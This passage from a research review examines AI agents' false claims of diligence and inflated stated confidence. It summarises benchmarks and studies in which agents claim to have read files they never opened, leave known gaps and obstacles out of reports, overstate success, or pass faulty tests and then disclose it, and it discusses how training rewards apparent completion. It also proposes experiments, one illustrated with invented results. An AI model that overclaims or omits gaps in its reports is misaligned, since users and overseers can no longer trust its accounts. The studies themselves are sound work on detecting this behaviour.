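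The other method, MTCal, addresses persuasion. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured ordinary ECE separately at each turn and trained a small two-layer network to reduce it. The network computes a confidence score from a language model's activations and leaves the model unchanged. It can't be trained on ECE directly, because sorting answers into bins gives no smooth slope for training to follow. The researchers instead sorted the answers at each turn into bins by sequence likelihood, calculated each bin's accuracy, and trained the network to output that accuracy.

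The table compares ECE on TriviaQA before and after one persuasive follow-up.

| Model | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after | MTCal, before | MTCal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.417 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.436 | 0.582 | 0.077 | 0.031 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.264 | 0.309 | 0.083 | 0.092 |

The comparison favours MTCal because, unlike the stated scores, it learned from questions with known answers. Platt scaling, a standard method that rescales a score using known answers, is a fairer comparison. In Llama, its ECE rose from 0.129 to 0.264 after the persuasive message, so training on known answers does not explain all of MTCal's advantage. A version of the network trained without separating the turns also did worse after persuasion, with an ECE of 0.213. MTCal kept most of its advantage when trained on TriviaQA and tested on two other sets of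 questions.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also use the score in a procedure called ConfChat, which makes models harder to talk out of correct answers. ConfChat considers several candidates for each next token and ranks them by a weighted mix of the model's own probability and the MTCal score. From the second turn onward, it also includes the candidates from the first turn, so a well-supported original answer can still be chosen over the one the user is pushing. It raised accuracy on first answers by 1.3% on average and kept accuracy fairly stable through later persuasion in Llama-3.1-8B. It slows the model down because it calculates a confidence score for every candidate at every step.

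Outside users cannot apply MTCal to closed commercial models because it needs access to the model's activations, and they can apply P(Sufficient) only where the provider exposes the token probabilities it needs. Neither method changes what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, so a user in a long conversation will still see the model's own "95%" unless a developer displays the corrected score instead.

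## How diligence claims compare with recorded work

A prompt inflates a diligence claim only if the model would have claimed less without it. Researchers have measured this baseline mainly in agents, models that carry out a long task through tool calls and then write a report for the user. Even when nobody hints at the answer, agents often report work that their logs show they did not do.

### A benchmark of long but feasible reviews

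*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark whose task closely resembles the example of the 40 supplier contracts. An agent receives a folder of files, reviews them and writes a one-page brief. Some of the files contain planted defects, such as a payment service that stores full card numbers.

| Task | Files to review | Size in tokens | Planted defects |
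|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | 4 |
| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 53,616 | 1 |
| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 | 99,792 | 4 |
| Sign-off on a set of mathematical proofs | 240 | 380,878 | 3 |
| Sprint plan from a software team's backlog | 519 | 133,374 | 3 |

Every task was feasible. Among the eight proprietary models, even the proofs would fill only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can process at once). Those eight ran in their makers' command-line tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for the three tasks involving code that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

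The prompts applied no pressure and suggested no particular reply, but they did ask the agent to report how it had scoped its review. An agent that isn't asked about scope might make fewer claims about coverage, whether true or false.

Smyth and colleagues measured the work with software rather than a model's judgement. They counted a file as touched if a tool result contained at least one line found in no other file of the task, whether the agent opened the file, searched it or printed it in bulk. The file's name alone did not count. This rule is very lenient, since an agent that saw one such line of a 300-line file got credit for the whole file.

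Claude Opus 4.8 then read the agent's final message and any saved report, along with the list of touched and untouched files. It sorted the incomplete runs into three groups. In an explicit overclaim, the agent claimed to have read files in full when it had not touched at least one of them. In an omission, it made no such claim but did not disclose that its coverage was partial. In an admission, it disclosed this. Smyth and colleagues call overclaims and omissions together "misleading".

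A true statement can still mislead by what it omits. In one release check, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a module does not show its contents to the model, and the agent did nothing else with 85 of the modules.

### How often the reports were misleading

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). They explicitly overclaimed in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, did not disclose the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. The first two groups together make 80.4% of incomplete runs misleading. Explicit overclaims occurred in 35.9% of all runs.

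| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: overclaim | Incomplete runs: omission | Incomplete runs: admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
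| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |

The ranking of models depends heavily on whether one counts false statements about coverage or all misleading reports. Grok-4.6 made by far the fewest false statements, but about three-quarters of its incomplete reviews were misleading because they did not mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 was misleading least often, but every one of its misleading reports contained a false claim.

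False claims of a complete review were about as common in runs that had read under a tenth of the material as in runs that had read almost all of it, so they can't all be excused as an agent losing track of the last few files. In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one proof out of 240 and reported reading all 240 in full.

The lenient rule also means that 35.9% is probably too low an estimate of how often agents falsely claim to have read everything in these tasks. Only 19.3% of runs read every distinctive line, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines. Smyth and colleagues classify as complete a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol touched all 240 proofs, read 57% of the lines and reported that it had read all 240 files.

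Claims about care are even harder to catch. In a side test, the researchers gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model certified the proof, stating that every step was justified and that it had checked the argument line by line. The defective step was the only one in the file without a justification. In these runs, the model had restated that step in its correct form, as if it had reproduced the familiar proof instead of checking the one it was given. File access logs cannot expose this kind of claim, because the agent did open the file.

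The rates apply to long, tedious reviews, not to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. The model that judged the reports gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of incomplete runs, and most disagreements were between overclaim and omission. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but the judge's task was narrow because software had already established which files the agent had missed.

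### Missed defects

A false claim of a complete review matters more if the unread files contained something important. Runs with an explicit overclaim missed 58.2% of the planted defects, runs that did not mention the unread files missed 42.0%, and runs that touched every file missed 32.4%. Smyth and colleagues in one place describe the difference between the first and last groups as a 1.8 times higher chance of missing at least one defect, but 1.8 is the ratio of the average shares of defects missed.

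The overclaim itself did not cause the misses. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the time when it had not. Runs that admitted a gap had the highest miss rate, 76.8%, partly because many came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot. Their reports at least gave users a reason to look further. In one security audit, by contrast, Claude Fable 5 touched 41 of 100 files, said it had read the full source and missed all four defects. Because the pooled figures mix easy and hard tasks in different proportions, the ratio of 1.8 is only a rough guide to how much a user risks by believing an overclaim.

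### Delegating the reading to subagents

Many agents can hand parts of a task to subagents, which are copies of a model that work separately and return a summary. Delegation could make reports more truthful by getting more of the reading done. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 further runs with three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models. In half of the runs, the prompt required the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the review, and in the other half it prohibited them.

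| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with an explicit overclaim | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation clearly improved the work. Based on the percentages, misleading reports also fell, from 276 to 183 out of 600, because many more reviews were complete. But the models were no more honest about the remaining gaps. Reports admitting gaps fell from 66 to 12, and in five of the six models at least 84% of the incomplete delegated reviews were misleading. In the sixth, Claude Opus 5, five out of six were.

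Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation increases coverage without making the reports more honest. That fits the percentages, but the incomplete reviews in the two conditions differ. When an agent does all the reading itself, its transcript contains evidence of what it skipped. If a subagent skips a file and returns a confident summary, the main agent may have nothing in its context that reveals the gap. Smyth and colleagues include the subagents' logs when checking coverage, so in some of the misleading reports after delegation, the main agent may be repeating a subagent's false claims. They note that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 acknowledges that the model can relay subagents' claims without verifying them. The result is the same for the user, but to fix this problem the main agent would have to check its subagents' logs as well as its own.

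### Work reports from real projects

Coding agents' reports from everyday programming also contain many false or unsupported claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions recorded by developers who chose to log their work. They compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

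This figure is similar to OverclaimBench's 35.9% only by coincidence, because the two studies counted different things. Yang and colleagues counted any claim about the agent's work or its results that the records contradicted or did not support, including claims such as "this fix works", which are not diligence claims. They also left claims unresolved when the records were insufficient to judge them, so the true share may be higher. One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels, which is a weaker check than two people labelling independently.

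Yang and colleagues studied the kinds of unfaithful claims agents make using a different set of cases, in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. The reprompting experiments showed that models often give up correct answers when a user expresses doubt, so an admission alone is weak evidence that a claim was unfaithful. They therefore also checked each claim against the records. They classified 339 claims and set aside 56 that the records could not settle.

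Of the 339 claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the work. Another 45 misreported an observation, 42 gave a faulty technical explanation and 28 credited evidence to the wrong source, object or version. A few claims belong to more than one category. The most common type, with 110 claims, was overstated completeness, in which the agent said it had finished something although a required part was missing. This type is closest to a claim of having read every file. Only 13 claims misstated whether an action had happened or what it had changed, and 21 misstated the result of a check.

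Agents had often done real work even when their claims about it were false. In one session, an agent ran a code checker but kept only the line of output giving the number of files checked, then reported "All clean". That line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found an error. In another session, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally in the actual program. The plugin hung when the user tried it immediately afterwards. The logs would show both the check and the test, so confirming that an action took place is not enough to confirm a claim based on it.

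The 69.3% figure is based only on unfaithful claims that users noticed and agents admitted. Users are likely to notice a fix that fails when they run the program, and much less likely to notice that an agent skipped a file. False claims about how carefully an agent worked are therefore probably more common than their small share of this sample suggests. Resolving a challenge took a median of three further messages from the user and an average of 4.3. Yang and colleagues also used their categories to build a tool called FaithDetector, which checks reports against the records.

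### Plans, logs and reports

A report can also mislead by what it leaves out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the plan an agent stated before acting, the log of what it did and its final message to the user, using 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls from the same SWE-chat collection. A model extracted the separate steps from the plans and the separate claims from the final messages.

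On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log. That is unsurprising, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and a report that covered every action would be as long as the log. In a more useful test, a model had to reconstruct the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running commands, from the report alone. It scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. So someone who reads only the report learns little about how the agent worked, even if every claim in it is true.

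Reports were about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code. This difference is statistically significant but too small to help identify bad sessions. The paper's abstract omits it and states that completeness did not depend on whether a session needed correction.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift toward the plan when an agent abandons it, which would be a way of claiming work that the agent intended but did not do. They wrote each record as a sequence of action types and used the longest common subsequence (LCS), the largest number of steps that two sequences share in the same order. With P for the plan, L for the log and R for the report, they defined

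$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \frac{LCS(P,L)}{|P|}, \qquad \text{repair} = \frac{LCS(R,P) - LCS(R,L)}{|R|}$$

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. Across 2,327 sessions, the median repair was exactly zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55), and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports shift toward the plan when the agent has departed from it.

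Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, divergence is zero and the log contains the whole plan. Any part of the report that matches the plan then also matches the log, so repair cannot be above zero. More generally, repair cannot exceed divergence multiplied by |P|/|R|, so its upper limit rises with divergence. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but this does not remove the limit. The limit does not force repair to be positive, so some real drift is possible, but the correlation overstates the evidence for it.

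The study's most direct measure, a model's judgment of whether the log supported each claim, failed validation. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich judged 99 of the claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts and found support for 36% of them, while the model had found support for 67%. They therefore conclude only that the true share of unsupported claims is probably higher than the model's overall estimate of 35.3%. This failure shows why it matters that OverclaimBench used software to establish which files an agent had touched.

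Some of the hand-checked claims clearly overstated the work done. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had searched the text of the test files without running them. Another reported pushing its changes to a remote server, but its log ended with a command that only displayed their status.

### Measures in system cards

AI companies run their own tests for such claims and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes one test for deception in coding and another in which the model's search tool is broken.

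According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a test in which models summarised a coding session with failed tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

Despite that apparent progress, Fable 5 made an explicit overclaim in 73.6% of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The two results are compatible because the failures in the coding session are written in the text the model has to summarise, while the file-review transcript contains no notice that 59 files are unread. To find that out, the model has to compare the files it opened with those it was supposed to open. A model can therefore become much better at reporting visible failures without becoming better at reporting work it never started.

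Newer models have not improved on every measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section on "blocker deception". According to its summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This resembles an omission in OverclaimBench, except that here the model has already met the obstacle.

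How a model reports its own work has also affected a decision about release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model fell short partly in how it told users about the work it had done.

### Rewards for apparent completion

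Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents for appearing to finish. During reinforcement learning, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the agent's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. On an easy task, an agent that reports finishing the work has also done it, so it makes no difference whether the grader rewards the work or the report. On a long task, claiming to have finished is much easier than finishing. If the grader sees only a convincing report, a false claim of completion can score as well as a true one, and admitting a gap may score worse than either.

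Smyth and colleagues summarise several findings by others that fit parts of this account. Lang and colleagues (2024) showed that when human evaluators see only part of what a model does, training on their feedback can inflate their impression of its success. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that such training can make models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. Højmark and colleagues (2026) suggest that during reinforcement learning, models can become more responsive to what a grader seems to reward, in some cases putting task completion ahead of honesty.

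The closest evidence on diligence claims comes from OpenAI. It said its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. To reduce these claims, OpenAI trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. This does not refute OpenAI's diagnosis, because a model that learns to admit that a task is impossible may not learn to admit that it stopped partway through a possible one.

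The explanation has two versions. In the first, specification gaming, false claims earned high scores during training because the grader could not detect them. In the second, goal misgeneralisation, the training tasks were short enough that the agent always did the work it reported. Training therefore did not distinguish the goal of finishing from the goal of reporting completion, and the difference appeared only when users set longer tasks. A better grader would help in the first case, but the second would also require training tasks long enough that an agent might stop early.

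Smyth and colleagues did not test either version, saying that this was beyond the scope of their work. Their benchmark measures the behaviour of finished models, which other causes could also produce. For instance, a model may have learned from human writing to open a review by saying that it read everything. The instructions built into each command-line tool may also affect what its agent reports, and the benchmark ran each proprietary model only in its maker's tool. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same long tasks, one with a grader that reads only the final report and the other with a grader that also checks the log. If rewards for apparent completion cause the overclaims, the second copy should make far fewer of them.

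## What happens when a prompt asks for or suggests a claim of diligence

Agents often overstate their work even when the prompt gives no hint of the reply the user wants. Many real prompts do give a hint, as when users end a task with "confirm you checked everything" or ask afterwards, "You read it all carefully, didn't you?"

Suppose an agent has opened 28 of the 40 supplier contracts and the user writes, "Confirm that you read all 40." The agent could open the other 12 and then confirm, or it could reply that it has read only 28. It could also write "Confirmed, I read all 40 contracts" without opening the rest, which does what the user literally asked in a few words. Opening the other 12 would take many tool calls and thousands of tokens but end in the same reply. A user who sees only that reply can't tell whether the agent read all the contracts.

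This is a good reason to expect such prompts to inflate diligence claims, but researchers have barely tested whether they do. Most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

### Asking for a report of repairs

*Logical AI OS* (Yuan, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens when a prompt requires a model to account for its work. Yuan's software checks whether an answer follows the user's explicit requests, such as a minimum length, a number of list items or a forbidden word. In one experiment, the software gave a model with 7 billion parameters a list of the requests its answers had broken, along with the targets. The model had to correct only those failures and report on each one. It marked 25 as fixed, but 18 of those still failed the software's check.

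Of the 27 replies, 13 contained the model's report on its work but no answer. Nine replies also failed to meet a request that the original answer had met. Yuan did not adopt the approach for any answer.

The experiment is small, and the 25 items are not independent because some came from the same reply. It used prompts in Chinese and one model, compressed to run on modest hardware. In an audit of the checking software's original version, 49 of the 94 violations it reported in the structure of answers, such as the number of list items, were false. If similar errors affected this experiment, the count of 18 is too high.

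More importantly, Yuan did not include a condition in which the model made repairs without reporting on them, so the results can't show that the demand for a report caused the false claims. Models sometimes make such claims unasked. In a separate set of 233 answers, 29 stated their own length or claimed to meet the length requirement. Sixteen of these claims were false, 12 were true and one could not be checked. One answer of 438 characters claimed to exceed the required 501. No answer said outright that it was too short.

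Yuan also tested a general demand for care. When a model's answer missed a requirement, a follow-up told it to answer again and "make sure you meet all the requirements", without saying which one it had missed. Across 329 prompts, the number of fully compliant answers rose by 2 for an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model and by 6 for a reasoning model of the same size. Neither gain was statistically significant. The complete system, which named the missed requirements, raised the number by 54 and 47, respectively. It also controlled length while the model was writing, so naming the requirements may explain only part of those gains.

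The general demand therefore barely helped, but demands for checking and full effort did help Claude Opus 4.5 in the multiplication test, perhaps because it had been giving up early.

### Claims that skip an available check

A model can also present a conclusion as established without making the check that would establish it. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) measured how often this happens when the check takes a single tool call. Each task showed a table of five candidates and the rules for qualifying, but one field that could change the result was blank. The instructions defined a missing value as "unknown" rather than "false", prohibited assumptions, and gave the exact location where the tool could look up the value.

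Bronder counted an answer as unsupported if the model declared a candidate "established" while the missing value could still change the result, whether or not the answer was correct. In an earlier round, 11 of 21 unsupported answers happened to be correct.

Qwen3-32B made unsupported claims in 33 of 512 runs. Gemma 4 31B called the tool in all 512 of its runs and made none. This difference may not generalize, because Bronder ran Gemma with the sampling settings used for Qwen and the tasks were artificial. Of the 31 prompts that led Qwen to make an unsupported claim, 29 did so in only one of their two runs.

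Bronder then restored each of the 33 Qwen conversations to the point just after the claim and continued it three times, each with a different tool reply. The replies differed only in a one-character code that the prompt had already explained. The model withdrew all 33 claims when the code meant that the candidate did not qualify, and kept all 33 when the code supported the candidate. It also kept all 33 when the reply contained no value, although it still had no basis for them.

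An extra turn without information therefore did nothing to correct these claims. But the empty reply came from a tool, and a user asking "did you really check?" might have a different effect. Users' doubts led models to change their answers in the FlipFlop experiment, but Bronder's study did not include such a challenge. Also, the word "established" describes the evidence for an answer and only indirectly implies that the model checked it.

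### Whether models can describe their own conduct

Asking a model about its diligence makes sense only if it can describe its own conduct. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this by comparing models' predictions of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour. The study covered 12 model configurations and nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pushback in each of many school and university subjects. For each set, the researchers correlated predicted and measured rates across the conditions, which in this example are the subjects.

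| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a general description | +0.04 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, from a general description | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | +0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the questions | +0.35 |
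| The measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 |

Direct self-report was almost useless for predicting where a model would behave badly (correlation +0.04), partly because models often gave the same prediction for every condition, which scored zero. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, predicted that it would never give in to pushback in any subject. Predictions improved when models saw the questions, but asking about AI agents in general then worked just as well as asking models about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave and little knowledge specific to themselves.

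Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. On tests where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates for themselves that were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the rates they predicted for AI agents in general. The frontier models' self-reports were not significantly more accurate than the smaller models'.

These results concern predictions, whereas a diligence claim describes work already done, and the model may still have a record of that work in its context. In one comparison, showing models their own measured behaviour in other conditions raised the correlation to +0.19, but a separate model reading the same record reached +0.28. By analogy, an agent whose tool calls are still in its context has the information to report that it opened 28 files, though an outside reader of the log could report this equally well. The agent has no such record of how carefully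 it read the files.

Models can sometimes describe their recent conduct accurately, even when it is unflattering. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) asked Claude models for a final report on coding tasks they had passed by fitting their code to a faulty test. The models disclosed this in all 55 reports, although Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it unprompted in any of their 52 cases. The request was neutral, so the result does not show how the models would have responded if the user had asked them to confirm that the code was sound.

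*The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), by a single author, suggests that what models report about bias in their answers depends on how the question is worded. Two Claude models estimated quantities such as the population of Senegal after reading a misleading figure. They named the figure almost 100% of the time when the prompt asked them to list anything that *could* bias their estimate, but in 5% to 9% of replies when it asked only for what *did* change their estimate. In separate runs, the figure clearly shifted the typical estimate in only 8 of 60 combinations of model and problem.

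The drop is less dramatic than it looks, because "could" and "did" are different questions, and it was correct to say that a misleading figure could bias an estimate. The study also scored the second question more strictly. Under the original rule, a sample of those replies counted as naming the figure 42% to 79% of the time. The paper's reviewers were AI models, and its evidence that the replies reflected real influence rests on few cases. It still suggests caution about asking an agent "Could you have missed anything?", because almost any agent can correctly answer yes, whether it opened 28 contracts or all 40.

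### More reasoning effort and more described care

Sometimes a model describes more care because it has taken more care. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 scientific papers. They did this at both low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. They then searched bibliographic databases for a match to each reference.

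| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| References matched to a real publication | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| References with no acceptable match | 12.4% | 6.8% |
| Median length of the reasoning summary | 74 words | 248 words |

The share of matched references rose in every field, by 1.8 to 12.0 percentage points. The summaries of the model's reasoning also described more caution and more checking of authors, titles and dates. Since the references did improve, the increase in described care was at least partly justified. But the references were measured in percentages and the summaries by ratings, so subtracting one from the other can't show how much of the increase was inflation.

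Within each effort setting, summaries that described more checking did not consistently go with better references. One possible reason is that difficult papers led the model to write more about caution and also made real references harder to recall. Longer summaries also have more room to mention checks, and the summaries leave out some of the model's reasoning. It is therefore unclear whether the checking helped, but a user can't safely assume that the summaries describing the most checking come with the best reference lists.

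The model also had no search tool, so it could only "check" a reference against what it could recall. A user who took a mention of checking to mean that the model had looked the reference up would be wrong, even if the model had reasoned carefully.

Mobini and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed a setting that directly controls how much the model reasons, so their result does not show that telling a model to be careful would have a similar effect. Yuan's general demand for care had little effect, but Yuan tested it on much smaller models and a different task.

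### Admissions after a challenge

A user who doubts a diligence claim may ask, "Did you really read them all?" If the agent apologises and says it skipped some, the admission is not necessarily more reliable than the original claim, though it seems more believable because it is against the agent's interest. A model can admit a lapse in response to an accusation as easily as it can claim diligence when asked to confirm it.

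Chatbots will even accept blame for errors they have no record of. In an example from *Chatbot apologies* (2025), a user opens a conversation by saying an answer from the other day was wrong. The chatbot accepts this and offers to correct the mistake, then asks what the topic was. It has no way to tell from the conversation whether the complaint is justified.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found that when users disagreed with models, the models kept their original claim in 58.7% of replies with an apology and 68.1% of replies without one. The share of replies with an apology rose from 22.5% after mild challenges to 42.4% after strong ones. An apology is therefore weak evidence that a model has changed its position, and even weaker evidence that its earlier claim was false.

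Agents also differ greatly in how readily they go along with a user. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and software on coding tasks, and in some of these the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the false claim in all six of their replies without mentioning the contradiction. Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did this. An agent like Codex or Gemini 3.5 Flash might well agree with a user who wrongly said it had skipped files, although the study did not test this.

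A false admission can also harm the user, who may pay for the same review twice. It complicates research that uses admissions to find false claims, so Yang and colleagues did not rely on admissions alone.

### The missing experiment

No experiment published on arXiv up to early December 2026 appears to have tested how leading questions about diligence, or repeated prompts such as "did you really check?", affect a model's claims about the same work. Smyth and colleagues used neutral prompts in OverclaimBench and asked no follow-up questions, so their rates provide a baseline but do not show the effect of a leading prompt.

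*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) has the most similar design. It kept the task the same and compared two versions of each message that tools returned to agents, one with a disclosure and one without. In all but one of the groups of tasks, agents overclaimed much less when they received the disclosure. The effect of a prompt like "You read it all, didn't you?" could be quite different because, unlike a disclosure, it contains no evidence about the task.

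An experiment to settle the question could borrow Bronder's method of restarting a conversation from a saved point. Researchers would first collect finished file reviews, some complete and some incomplete according to the logs. They would save each conversation just before the agent wrote its report, since an earlier claim in the transcript might lead the model to repeat itself. They would then continue each one with several different messages:

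- A neutral question: "How many of the 40 contracts did you open?"
- The same question after an irrelevant remark, because such remarks alone have raised stated confidence.
- A question that suggests diligence: "You read all 40 carefully, didn't you?"
- A question that suggests negligence: "You skipped some, didn't you?"

Every message would ask the agent to end its reply with the number of contracts it had opened, so that software could compare the number with the log. The agent would have no access to tools at this stage, so it could not open more contracts before replying. Any average difference between replies to different messages, beyond random variation, would therefore come from the message, and a higher average count than the neutral question produced would be inflation.

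The complete reviews matter as much as the incomplete ones. The invented results below show the percentage of agents that claim to have opened all 40 contracts.

| | Neutral question | Question suggesting diligence | Question suggesting negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that opened all 40 | 95% | 99% | 60% |
| Agents that opened fewer | 50% | 80% | 15% |
| Difference | 45 points | 19 points | 45 points |

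In this example, suggesting diligence raises false claims from 50% to 80%. It also makes the reply less informative, because agents that did the work and agents that did not give more similar answers. Suggesting negligence lowers false claims among incomplete reviews to 15%, which looks like a large gain in honesty, but it also leads many agents that did all the work to deny it. The difference between the two groups is the same as with the neutral question, so the suspicious wording makes both groups less likely to claim diligence without making their answers better at distinguishing the groups.

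A second version of the experiment would leave the tools switched on. If agents responded to "confirm that you read all 40" by opening the remaining contracts before they confirmed, the higher claim would be accurate. A third version would repeat "Did you really check?" several times after the agent's first report, again with both complete and incomplete reviews, to see whether the agents' answers moved toward the log or toward what the user seemed to suspect. Each version would need to test several models, because agents vary so much in how they respond to pushback.

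This design works for claims about how many files an agent opened, but a claim to have read them "carefully" would be harder to test. Researchers could plant an error in a file and see whether agents that claimed to have checked every line reported it, although a careful reader can miss an error too.

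## How to detect inflated confidence

A controlled comparison is easy to run for stated confidence, though none has yet been run for claims of diligence. It requires a set of questions with known answers and a few versions of one prompt, and it works even when researchers can see only a model's replies.

### The paired-prompt test

Suppose a company suspects that its staff inflate a model's confidence by ending requests with "You're certain about this, right?" It could test the phrase in five steps.

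1. Collect several hundred questions of the kind the staff ask, with known answers. Include hard ones, because a model that reports 98% on everything leaves no room for a rise.
2. Write three versions of the prompt that differ in one sentence. The neutral version has no added sentence, the leading version ends with the staff's phrase, and the third has an irrelevant remark in the same place, such as "It has been raining here since Monday."
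3. Ask every question under every version, each time in a new conversation. Keep the confidence scale and any sample reply the same, since both affect the scores.
4. Record the answer, the stated confidence and whether the answer is correct.
5. For each question, subtract the neutral result from the result under each of the other versions. Average the changes in confidence and in accuracy separately.

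If stated confidence rises by 6 points under the leading prompt and accuracy rises by 1, the prompt has inflated confidence by 5 points. If the irrelevant remark raised confidence by 4 points and left accuracy unchanged, most of the rise came from adding a sentence, and only about 2 points came from what the staff's phrase suggests. Banning the phrase would then achieve little if people added some other sentence instead. Without testing the irrelevant remark, the company would have attributed the whole rise to the phrase. This mistake is realistic, since irrelevant remarks produced a rise more than half as large as praise did in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Testing several phrases of each kind would also be safer, because a single one may have an unusual effect.

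A prompt can also change how often the reply contains a usable score. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a 2026 study of models that grade answers, between 1.8% and 10.7% of requests for confidence failed, depending on which of three equivalent wordings was used. If a leading prompt makes a model omit the score on its least certain answers, the average of the remaining scores rises even though none of them changed. The company should therefore compare only questions with a usable score under every version, and report how many it dropped.

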